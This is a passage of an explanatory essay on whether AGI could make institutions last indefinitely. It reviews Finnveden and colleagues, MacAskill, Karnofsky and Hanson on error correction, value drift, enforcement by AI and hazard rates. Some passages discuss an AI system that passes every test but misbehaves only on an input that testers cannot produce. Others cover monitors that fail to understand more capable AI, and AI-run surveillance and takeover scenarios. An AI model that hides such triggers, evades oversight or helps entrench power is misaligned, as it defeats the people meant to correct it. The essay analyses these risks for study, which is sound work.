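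Digital storage makes exact copying possible. The simplest protection against errors is to keep several copies of each piece of data and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being wrong before the next repair, and copies fail independently, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 repairs. With five copies it will be wrong about once in 100,000 repairs, and with eleven about once in 2 billion.

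Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several machines. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so even a very large calculation remains feasible.

These figures depend on copies failing independently. A meteor that hits a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so an institution would have to keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of the argument solid, and it rests on well-understood engineering.

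### Making AGI pursue the goal

A stored goal has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Human institutions have to rely on officials who also want money, status or an easy life. AGI could replace these officials if people knew how to align it with the institution's goal. Finnveden and colleagues call an AGI aligned if it is good at achieving the goal and any failures are accidents rather than attempts to defeat the goal.

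Nobody had solved the alignment problem when Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022, but they thought a solution was likely with enough time and effort. Developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated emergencies, and they may learn to read its internal computations. A lasting institution would need only a fairly easy version of alignment, because human-level AI would be enough and the AI's goals could differ slightly from those of the institution's founders. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods because it could ban faster rivals. If people deployed AGI widely without solving alignment, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world.

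An aligned system might still drift. A system that helps to run a country for a thousand years has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its goals even if every computer works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- For an important decision, the institution could start up an unchanged copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask for a ruling.
- The ruling might depend on how someone had presented the facts, so the institution could brief many copies differently and compare their answers.
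- Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. An AI engineer might spend years on a new design, for example, while fresh copies checked each step.
- If the copies could not agree, the institution could choose a safe option and keep its systems away from that question in future.

An institution that feared drift enough could go further and ban philosophy, or stop technological progress, so that it would rarely face a new question. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. But a civilisation that stagnated before it could leave Earth would eventually die out, because the ageing sun will make the planet uninhabitable.

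They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal sources of drift it wanted to, though they are less sure of this than of the rest of the argument. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot show that they have identified every way a system's goals might change.

### Preventing disruption

The last part of the argument concerns what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, which is one that has uncontested military and economic superiority, can produce as many aligned AI systems as it needs, and tries to stay in power.

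Natural disasters would rarely threaten such an institution. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a risk of about 1 in 10,000 that a natural catastrophe will permanently end human civilisation this century. Asteroids and volcanoes endanger humanity mainly because dust could block sunlight and kill crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

Human opponents would have little leverage because AI would do all the institution's essential work. They could not bring the institution down by going on strike, so they would have to attack it. In the most extreme version of this scenario, the institution would assign one AGI to watch each person at all times. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced AI chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would have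 cost about $88,000, and watching everyone about seven times the world's annual economic output.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore rely on computing becoming much cheaper and the world much richer. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 100, the cost would be about 7 percent of the world's 2022 output. They also doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

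They are most uncertain about computer security in this less intrusive approach, because a single attack might do more damage where power is centralised. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, which could be stronger than any institution from Earth. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and give at least a 20 percent chance that this is feasible.

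Finnveden and colleagues call this part of the argument solid too, but it assumes an institution that is already dominant. It does not cover how an institution would become dominant despite opposition from everyone who would lose power.

### A constitution enforced by AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill illustrates their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought. He imagines a hegemon, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It takes four steps:

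1. It aligns an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself. Alternatively, the hegemon could design all military and police AI to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal systems, and to consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
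4. As the enforcing systems learn, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals.

Suppose the constitution limits presidents to two terms and a popular president wants a third. In an ordinary republic, she might appoint friendly judges or win over the generals. If AGI enforced the constitution, the soldiers and police would be machines that refused unconstitutional orders, and the AGI would decide what the limit meant. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

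Step 4 differs most from how institutions have lasted until now. Each generation of judges learns the law from the one before, so small changes can accumulate. Likewise, in Stinchcombe's loop, an institution's state each year depends on its state the year before. A reloaded original would tie every later year directly to the first, so an error in one year would not automatically carry over to the next. However, the original would have no information about events since its creation, and its rulings would depend partly on what the institution told it.

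The constitution's contents could still change, because the hegemon could include a procedure for amendments and the AGI would enforce that too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as changes made through voting or moral reflection. Only the procedure would then need to last, and voters could use it to replace everything else.

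MacAskill thinks a global hegemon is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI, but his example can work without one. A country could use AGI to enforce a constitution within its own borders, and the constitution might last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also use AGI to enforce a treaty between them. Each would need to verify that the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of neural weights than anyone had in 2025.

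### Why anyone might want this

Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone will build them. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that its founders could never change, and that people may end up with fairly similar values after enough thought. They also don't claim that lasting institutions would become possible as soon as AGI exists, since developing AI that is stable enough could take longer.

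They do give some reasons to expect people to try to make institutions last indefinitely. Some rulers have wanted their influence to last. The pharaoh Akhenaten, for example, suppressed the worship of every god except Aten and gave monuments names proclaiming that they would stand forever, but Egyptians gradually returned to the old religion after his death. People with more modest aims might still want permanent protection against a weapon that could destroy civilisation. Rivals who distrust each other might also build AI systems to enforce a compromise, because it would then no longer depend on either side's good faith.

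Rulers might also need much greater stability just to keep power during their own lives. If AGI made political and technological change a hundred times faster, they would live through a century's worth of change every year. The measures they took to survive this could make it cheap to extend their rule much further. Finnveden and colleagues think reaching agreement with other powers would be a much bigger obstacle than the expense.

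Their most general reason resembles a hazard-rate calculation. Suppose that each year a society has a 0.1 percent chance of entering a state that it will never leave. The chance that it has done so is about 63 percent after 1,000 years and more than 99 percent after 5,000. On these assumptions, an open society eventually ends. But the calculation applies only if permanent states exist and remain reachable, which the rest of the argument has to establish.

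### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

Finnveden and colleagues define an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterward, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial chance. Examples include human extinction and a moment when independent groups set off into space in different directions and can never again coordinate.

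Finnveden and colleagues judge uncertainty from the position of a very well-informed observer, such as someone who has watched millions of similar civilisations develop. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in as a situation in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires deciding who is able to make a change. That is difficult if, for example, somebody has created beings who could change the system but were designed not to want to. They admit that their own definition treats a rash decision the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and remains open to argument.

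MacAskill calls their definition the best he knows, but he still finds "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests a state that nobody can escape, while many of the cases that worry him involve powerful people who could change society but never will. Defining lock-in as any state likely to persist does not help much, because a loose version would include too many things and a strict one would leave out a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The strict version would also miss events that influence what comes later without fixing any one state. If the United States rather than China became the global hegemon, for example, that could affect the long-run future even if the US government later changed completely.

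He also sees no clear line between lock-in and other lasting influence, because nobody can say exactly how large a fall in uncertainty has to be to count as lock-in. He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which requires that the effects could easily not have occurred, that they can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that they predictably change the expected value of the future.

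MacAskill uses his conditions to answer the objection that the effects of present actions will eventually fade and that human extinction is the only exception. He argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually, and he gives aliens about an even chance of settling this part of space if nothing on Earth did. If both chances are one half, this part of space would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who inhabits the future, so judging its long-run value already requires comparing different civilisations.

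*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that "persistent path-dependence" may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because the word gets the point across. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson took MacAskill's earlier phrase, "value lock-in", to mean the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. That is narrower than persistent path-dependence, because the effects of a choice can last while values go on changing.

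A process is path dependent in the narrow sense if it becomes harder to reverse over time. Neither lock-in nor persistent path-dependence requires this. Three hypothetical cases show how the ideas differ.

| Case | Does reversal get harder over time? | Lock-in? | Persistent path-dependence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each new railway line makes it more expensive to change the track gauge, but railways will disappear within a few centuries | Yes | No | No |
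| An immortal ruler who came to power by luck could resign at any time but almost certainly never will | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| The world settles permanently on one of two equally good languages | Yes | Yes | No, because the choice does not affect how good the future is |

The immortal ruler is the most important case for the argument about AI. Her rule lasts because she never changes her mind and nobody can stop her. It does not need increasing returns, since her subjects may have been as unable to remove her on her first day in power as they are a thousand years later.

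### More control and less disruption

MacAskill divides the causes of persistent path-dependence into two groups. The first gives people more control over the future:

- **AGI-based institutions** could enforce a founder's goals after the founder's death.
- **Immortality** could keep the same people in power. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind and put a copy in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army.
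- **Designed beings** could inherit exactly the values their creators wanted. Most new beings would probably be AI systems, but parents might also be able to choose their children's preferences. A dictator would then have no need to spy on citizens, because they would sincerely support him.
- **Self-modification** could let people fix their own beliefs. A religious believer might choose a faith that no evidence could ever shake.

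The second group reduces disruption. A society that had discovered nearly every important technology would face few further shocks from new inventions, and advanced AI could help its leaders foresee other dangers. A world government or a single dominant country would have no outside rivals. Even without either, borders might stop moving if defence became permanently much easier than attack.

MacAskill thinks this last possibility is especially plausible in space. An attacker would have to cross many light years, probably in full view of the defender. Whoever first acquired a star system might therefore keep it indefinitely, so the rules for sharing out star systems would have very long-lasting effects. A footnote in the version of the essay in the *Better Futures* series clarifies that secure borders alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread across them.

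From all this, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with equal probability. Events that raised the chance of one outcome to 79 percent would reduce the variance by a third. His estimate therefore leaves much undecided in 2100. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

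He presents the figure as his own view, not a calculated result, and it depends heavily on when AGI arrives. When he wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he put the chance that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years at more than one in three. He uses the term for a period in which AI capabilities grow at an accelerating rate. He expects it to concentrate power in one country or alliance and to give its leaders strong reasons to secure their position.

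MacAskill also argues that people with power usually try to keep it, and he cites purges by Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, among others. These purges are good evidence of the motive but poor evidence that rulers succeed, since Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and Pol Pot's less than four.

His essay is about short periods with lasting effects, but its bibliography cites no scholarship on critical junctures. Its political science comes mainly from international relations research on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. His requirement that events could easily have gone another way resembles Capoccia and Kelemen's idea of contingency, but he does not use their methods for showing that a particular choice was open. Finnveden and colleagues come slightly closer to this field when they compare gradual stabilisation to how new regimes consolidate power, which political scientists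 have studied.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler might achieve permanent rule without having the technology for it at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time, they find ways to make a further 20 years very likely, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving fast enough never to fall back.

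Leaders might also entrench more over time, first securing only their own positions and later fixing particular laws. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knew how to make an institution permanent, and MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to pass it. He suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have passed it. Some of their values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years, and a country that still held those values might one day build them into AGI-enforced institutions.

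The same process could favour careful decisions. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill proposes that the leading country pause the development of the most advanced AI for one month. If its leaders needed more time, they could extend the pause by another month, and then by several. A one-month pause would be much easier to agree on than one lasting decades, but repeated extensions could make it just as long.

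Whether a regime could last forever in this way depends on how its chance of failure changes over time. The table uses invented numbers, since MacAskill gives none. The first period lasts 10 years, and each one after that lasts twice as long as the one before. In one case, the regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period it reaches, while in the other, that chance starts at 10 percent and halves with each new period.

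| Periods completed | Years since the start | Chance of survival if every period has a 10 percent risk | Chance of survival if the risk halves each period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 30 | 81 percent | 86 percent |
| 5 | 310 | 59 percent | 82 percent |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35 percent | 81 percent |
| 20 | 10,485,750 | 12 percent | 81 percent |
| No limit | Forever | 0 percent | 81 percent |

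Each period is twice as long as the last, so if the risk in every period is 10 percent, the regime's yearly risk of falling drops from about 1 percent in the first decade to about 0.002 percent in the tenth period, which lasts 5,120 years. But the longer periods exactly cancel this improvement, so the regime will almost certainly fall eventually.

According to the footnotes in *Better Futures*, the chance of surviving forever is in general above zero only if the hazard rate h(t) has a finite total over all future time, ∫h(t)dt. This requires the hazard to fall faster than 1/t. If the risk is a constant 10 percent per period, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is just too slow. If the risk halves each period, the hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/t², which is fast enough.

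In MacAskill's story about the world government, the leaders make each longer period "very likely". This fits both columns of the table, so the story does not show which case applies.

Lasting for millions of years is less demanding than lasting forever. Even with a 10 percent risk in every period, about one regime in eight would survive for ten million years, although half would fall within the first thousand years. But Finnveden and colleagues call an institution very stable only if it has a very high probability of lasting, and a one-in-eight chance is much lower than that.

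Both columns also assume that every risk keeps shrinking. Suppose instead that one cause of failure had a constant chance of one in a million per year, about what Ord's estimate for natural catastrophes implies for humanity. The regime would then have at most a 37 percent chance of surviving a million years and at most about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average hazard rate of about 1 in 10 million per year, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 1.1 percent rate implied by the record of regimes founded in social revolutions.

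## Whether AI would remove the causes of institutional change

A regime that used AI to cut its yearly risk of ending from 1.1 percent to 0.1 percent would last about eleven times as long on average. Its legacy would be longer but of a familiar kind. AI would change how persistence works only if that risk fell towards zero for reasons that no longer depended on people's continued support.

The condition about support matters because people have sustained every lasting institution until now, and people can leave, lose interest or die. We can apply it by imagining that everyone who supports an institution suddenly stopped. The Venetian republic would have collapsed, because merchants ran its councils and sailors manned its fleet. A state might carry on if its army, police and tax offices consisted of machines that enforced its constitution.

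AI would also have to deal with every cause of change, because their risks add up. Suppose that turnover, discretion, ambiguity, opponents, rivals, shocks and changes of mind each give an institution a 0.2 percent chance of ending in any year. Half of these institutions would end within about 49 years. If AI removed six of the seven causes, half would still end within about 346 years.

The criticalness score that Capoccia and Kelemen proposed in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) cannot identify a break of this kind. Its time factor is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the legacy's length to the juncture's length. After a ten-year juncture, that factor is about 2.3 for a legacy of a century and 11.5 for a legacy of a million years. If the probabilities are equal, the million-year legacy scores only five times as high. On this measure, permanence is a matter of degree, and an institution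 that survived a steady risk by luck scores the same as one that lasted equally long but faced almost no risk.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, asked why so many emperors and dictators had failed to keep their societies as they were. He used "lock-in" to mean that features such as who rules or which religion dominates stay fixed indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years. He thought technology could remove several obstacles to lock-in, including death, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor their subjects. He was much less sure that it could end competition between societies.

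Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this century could be the most important in history. He named lock-in as one of the weakest points in that argument and was "far from confident" in his reasoning about it. He thought most of the argument would hold without lock-in, because this century could still be people's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

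### Turnover of rulers and generations

When a ruler dies, the successor may have different goals. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer if people did not age. Both claims can be true, because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them, but a death in office can change a regime's policies a great deal even when the regime survives.

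AGI would not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. Karnofsky adds that populations might stop changing. He imagines that "digital people", minds that run on computers, could quickly fill a region to the limit of its resources. If none of them died, no new generation would replace them.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that immortality does not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software also changes and eventually stops working well, even though it does not age as bodies do. He also doubts that AGI would store its values in a separate part of its mind, where learning could not affect them.

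Finnveden and colleagues share that last doubt, so they propose checking experienced systems against fresh copies. They trace changes in human values to hunger and other physical conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Engineers might build a system that was indifferent to hunger, age and pressure, but it would still have to learn about the changing world it governed. AI could plausibly end turnover, but Hanson is right that this would not guarantee that an immortal ruler's goals stayed the same.

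### Discretion in enforcement

On 9 October 1989, East German police and soldiers in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march past them. The Communist Party lost its constitutional monopoly on power less than two months later. Officials usually exercise discretion more routinely, such as by inspecting some factories and not others. In both cases, a rule's effect depends on what the people enforcing it are willing to do.

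AGI could take over this work. A system that shared the institution's goal would have no career to protect and no relatives among the demonstrators. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many regimes have been fairly stable even though their officials cared mostly about things other than the regime's goals. They expect staying stable to be much easier for an institution that starts with loyal AI systems, tests them on foreseeable situations and often resets them to a previously tested state.

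In Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, removing discretion prevents drift and conversion, because both rely on a gap between the rules and what people do. Displacement and layering (adding new rules beside the old ones) remain possible.

Layering is the more serious problem for an institution that AGI enforces. Suppose a constitution limits presidents to two terms. A president nearing the end of her second term creates a national security council, makes herself its chair for life and gradually gives the council control of the budget. Nobody has broken the term limit, and AGI continues to enforce it perfectly, but the presidency has less and less power.

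The founders could respond by having the AGI review every new rule and veto any that defeated the constitution's purpose. But the AGI would then need discretion to judge that purpose, and conversion would become possible again if its judgement were faulty or if someone could influence it.

Enforcing rules literally does not reliably prevent drift. Japan's electoral system drifted because officials kept allocating the same number of seats to each district after people had moved to the cities. A machine that applied those numbers more exactly would not have helped. Founders therefore have to choose between an enforcer that follows the wording of the rules, even if changing circumstances make them ineffective, and one that interprets the rules and might do so badly.

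Displacement depends on who can veto it. If the AGI can block any replacement of the constitution, reformers would have to defeat it or persuade whoever still controls it. But if a legislature can replace the constitution by an ordinary vote, perfect enforcement does not prevent displacement, and the machines will enforce the new rules as well as they did the old ones.

Discretion has also helped some harsh institutions last. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief. This leniency probably made the law easier to tolerate. Exact enforcement would have produced more executions and perhaps an earlier demand for reform. If machines enforced all of an institution's rules, the institution could therefore become less secure if it still needed public consent.

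### Cases the founders never foresaw

People can change an institution without amending its rules if those rules are ambiguous, as American judges have done with the US Commerce Clause. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill proposes to prevent this by reloading the original AGI and asking it what the institution's constitution means. The AGI would give a ruling, but it is less clear that the founders would have given the same one, or that they would have agreed on one.

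Suppose a constitution gives every citizen one vote, and three centuries later people learn to copy their minds. Someone asks whether each copy may vote, and the institution puts the question to 100 fresh copies of the original AGI. Half of them hear first about equality, and most of these say yes. The others hear first that a rich citizen could make a million copies of himself before an election, and most of these say no. The institution can pool the answers, but the result then depends on how many copies received each briefing.

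Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest three signs that new information has corrupted a system's values:

- Its conclusions contradict values that the original stated clearly.
- A less informed copy, after hearing an accurate summary of its reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule the original never wanted broken.
- Its judgement varies with the order of the arguments or with other details that, by its own standards, should not matter.

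A clear contradiction is fairly easy to detect. The check by a less informed copy is more doubtful, because knowing less doesn't make the copy more faithful to the original goal. Many of the men who wrote the American constitution would have been confident that a republic where women voted had gone wrong. Someone who had seen it work might have persuaded them otherwise, and it isn't obvious which opinion should count as the original. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the difference between drift and a proper response to new facts depends on the goal.

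If a ruling varies with the order of the arguments, the original values probably contain no answer. A cautious institution would then fall back on a safe option, which in the voting case might be to deny copies the vote. That would still be a new decision about who governs, and the copies would have good reason to object.

A more basic difficulty is that people state goals using concepts whose meanings can change. For example, the meaning of "citizen" would become less clear if people could copy themselves. Finnveden and colleagues consider such shifts an especially hard source of drift to handle.

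A fresh copy that knew nothing of earlier rulings might contradict them. If it followed them, small departures could accumulate as they do among human judges, although the institution could still check whether the original would have accepted the whole series.

To last, an institution needs answers to new questions that everyone who matters will obey, even if some of those answers are wrong. One AGI with the final word could supply them. Finnveden and colleagues prefer a central interpreter because separate ones might reach different conclusions and come into conflict. Consulting the original would therefore do more to end disputes about the rules than to keep their meaning constant. Whoever chose which questions to ask, and how to describe the facts, would also have a new way to change the institution.

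### Whether AI systems keep to their instructions

Machine enforcers and interpreters are useful to an institution only if they follow its instructions. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that, when they wrote, people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling each other.

The fact that alignment is unsolved is a stronger objection to relying on present AI systems than to the long-run claim of lock-in, which allows plenty of time to solve it. A company in a competitive market has reason to sell its most capable systems, but a dominant institution could use older, weaker and slower ones that it understood better. The problem is more pressing for a ruler who wants to replace the army with AI soon, because the machines could themselves bring down the regime.

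Letting copies of an AI check each other helps only against errors they make independently. If eleven copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if there is also a 0.1 percent chance that something misleads all of them at once, the majority will be wrong about once in 1,000 votes, and adding more copies will not lower that rate.

Even thorough testing might miss some faults. Finnveden and colleagues describe a system that passes every test and misbehaves only when it receives an input that testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that is extremely hard to solve but easy to check. They suggest supervising the system closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, and inspecting its internal computations for signs of bad intentions. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing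 to commit the necessary resources could eventually build AGI transparent enough for such inspection.

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarises an argument by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that training a mind on data tells developers little about what it will want in circumstances unlike its training. If they are right, the problem would be greatest for an institution meant to last a million years, because it would face far more unfamiliar circumstances than any developer could test.

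### Opponents

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that succeed because soldiers or police help or stand aside from rebellions strong enough to defeat loyal forces. Reliable AI forces would prevent the first kind, and a large enough advantage in numbers and weapons would prevent the second. This is the part of the argument where the institution depends least on support, since the whole population could oppose it and still be unable to remove it.

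But some of a dominant institution's opponents might be AI systems. An aligned AGI monitoring a more capable one may not understand what that system is doing or why. The institution might therefore have to keep its own AI at the frontier or ban more capable systems. A ban would last only as long as the institution could detect every serious attempt to break it.

Persuasion could be another weakness. Most dictatorships censor ideas because their soldiers and officials might come to believe them. An institution with truly stable AI would have little need for censorship. But if its systems stayed loyal only because they had never encountered certain arguments, one of those arguments could turn them against the institution, even if no army could defeat it. Finnveden and colleagues think this unlikely, but they accept that the institution would then have to stop people from inventing or spreading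 such ideas.

### Outside rivals

The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after it had lasted about a century. Rivals can also change an institution without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier.

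AI does not obviously remove competition between countries as a cause of change. If two countries both have AGI, each can still attack, threaten or outgrow the other, and might attract the other's citizens. Karnofsky therefore treats competition as the one source of instability that technology alone seems unlikely to end.

Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an institution that is already dominant. They argue that they need only show that a world government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted one. They note that such a government has not been technologically possible for long, so its absence so far is weak evidence against it.

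This is a fair defence of a claim about what is possible, but it does not support the stronger claim that AI would drive an ordinary country's hazard rate towards zero. The stronger claim requires an explanation of how the rivals disappear, and Karnofsky offers three possibilities.

One is that the first country to automate research gains an enormous lead. He suggests that being a few months ahead could be worth several centuries of progress. For three months to equal 300 years, research would have to run 1,200 times as fast as before. This would also require that no rival steal the technology, build its own version or attack while it still could.

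MacAskill describes a slower route to dominance in *How to make the future better*. A country or company with a temporary lead could claim unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system. These could include a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, enough to outgrow every rival without a war. But rivals would probably see the rockets leaving, and they would have strong reason to interfere before the lead became permanent.

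Karnofsky's second possibility is that the major powers foresee this danger and agree to divide up the galaxy. The agreement would have to last as long as the institutions it protected. If AGI enforced it, its durability would depend on the same questions about discretion and ambiguity, and the parties might also distrust each other's machines. Still, equal powers could make such a treaty, so this route does not require one power to dominate first.

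Finally, settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. That would let many separate institutions last, each in its own territory. Nobody knows whether defence would be easier, because that depends on weapons and defences that do not exist.

Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument offers only one plausible route to a takeover, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he considers that unlikely. The treaty and defensible settlements that Karnofsky describes partly answer this objection, since neither requires a sudden leap by one system. They show that rivalry could end in more than one way, but not that any of them is probable.

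Competition might also continue but still have a predictable result. Hanson argues that in a stable universe, competition could gradually favour whichever values best help their holders to compete. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy full of beings that do little except strive for resources. Such an outcome could qualify as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, because far fewer futures would remain likely. But it would not require any institution's hazard rate to fall to zero, because no particular institution would have to survive.

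Even a world government would eventually face rivals. Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth's civilisation to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also put first contact billions of years away. This rules out permanent lock-in, but an institution that lasted a billion years would still be unprecedented.

### Decay without rivals

Removing a government's rivals could lead it to decay from within. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that this might happen to a world government. His main analogy is software. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, which makes its parts depend on each other in unplanned ways. Each change then takes more work than the last, and eventually people discard the program and write another. He sees a similar pattern in legal systems, and notes that industries dominated by very few firms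 tend to innovate less.

Hanson also cites *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), a survival analysis of premodern states. It found that a state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by path dependence, that a regime becomes safer just by growing older.

Hanson's evidence is mixed. He reports that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age, although older firms grow more slowly. There must also be something to replace a declining institution. Ageing empires often fell to healthier neighbours, but a world government would have none, so it could become slow, wasteful and hard to reform and still survive.

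Whether an AGI-run institution would decay depends on how much of it stays fixed. In an online discussion, Finnveden estimated that heavy protection against copying errors would take a lot of resources if applied to all of an institution's data, but few if applied only to "a few crucial files", such as the minds of its main decision-makers. Those files would stay exactly the same, but the rest of the administration would still have to adapt to new conditions, and Hanson expects problems to arise there.

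### Shocks

New technology has often changed which institutions could succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shocks would stop once people had invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues argue that even before then, a new invention would be unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overthrow a dominant institution.

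They also think that disease would no longer disrupt institutions, because AI systems cannot catch biological infections. A computer virus could still spread among them, and an institution that ran the same few systems everywhere might be especially exposed. Error correction would make accidental mutations extremely rare, but a deliberate attack would remain possible if anyone were free to prepare one.

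The hardest shocks to exclude are those nobody has thought of, and past experience cannot rule them out. For an institution to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of failure must be no more than about 1 in 10 million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk was that low would take about 30 million years of observation without a failure, either from one institution or added up across many.

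Simulations could quickly cover millions of years, but they would include only the dangers that a person or an AI had put into them. Confidence in such a low hazard would therefore have to come mainly from theory. Relying on theory is reasonable for copying errors, which engineers understand well, but much less reasonable for politics.

### Changes of mind

China's leaders could have defended central planning but chose to dismantle much of it. Karnofsky observes that most governments now do not even want to keep things as they are, since they answer to voters who want their lives to improve. He suggests that this could change if technology advanced so far that little improvement remained possible. A government might then prefer to keep its society from changing.

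Few people may want lock-in, but Karnofsky argues that it does not require many to want it. A society that opposes it can change its mind in any later year, and might then need only a few years to make lock-in irreversible. He expects these opportunities to accumulate over time.

This reasoning holds only if the yearly chance of choosing lock-in stays high enough. If it started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, only about 18 percent of societies would ever choose lock-in. The chance might fall in this way if societies learned to recognise the danger and built safeguards against it.

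Safeguards against lock-in could themselves cause it. MacAskill has proposed that humanity spend a long period reflecting on its values, with rules to stop any one group from taking over in the meantime. He calls it a "lock-in paradox" that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse and more thorough lock-in. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to limit competition across the world would be well placed to make its own values permanent, and he thinks MacAskill underestimates how dangerous it would be.

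Rulers can change their minds, which also limits how far AI can free an institution from human support. A dictator who hands enforcement to AGI but keeps the power to switch it off no longer needs a loyal army, yet the regime can still end if she changes her mind. To remove that possibility, she would have to give up the switch voluntarily, and someone who had spent her life acquiring power might find that the hardest part of the plan.
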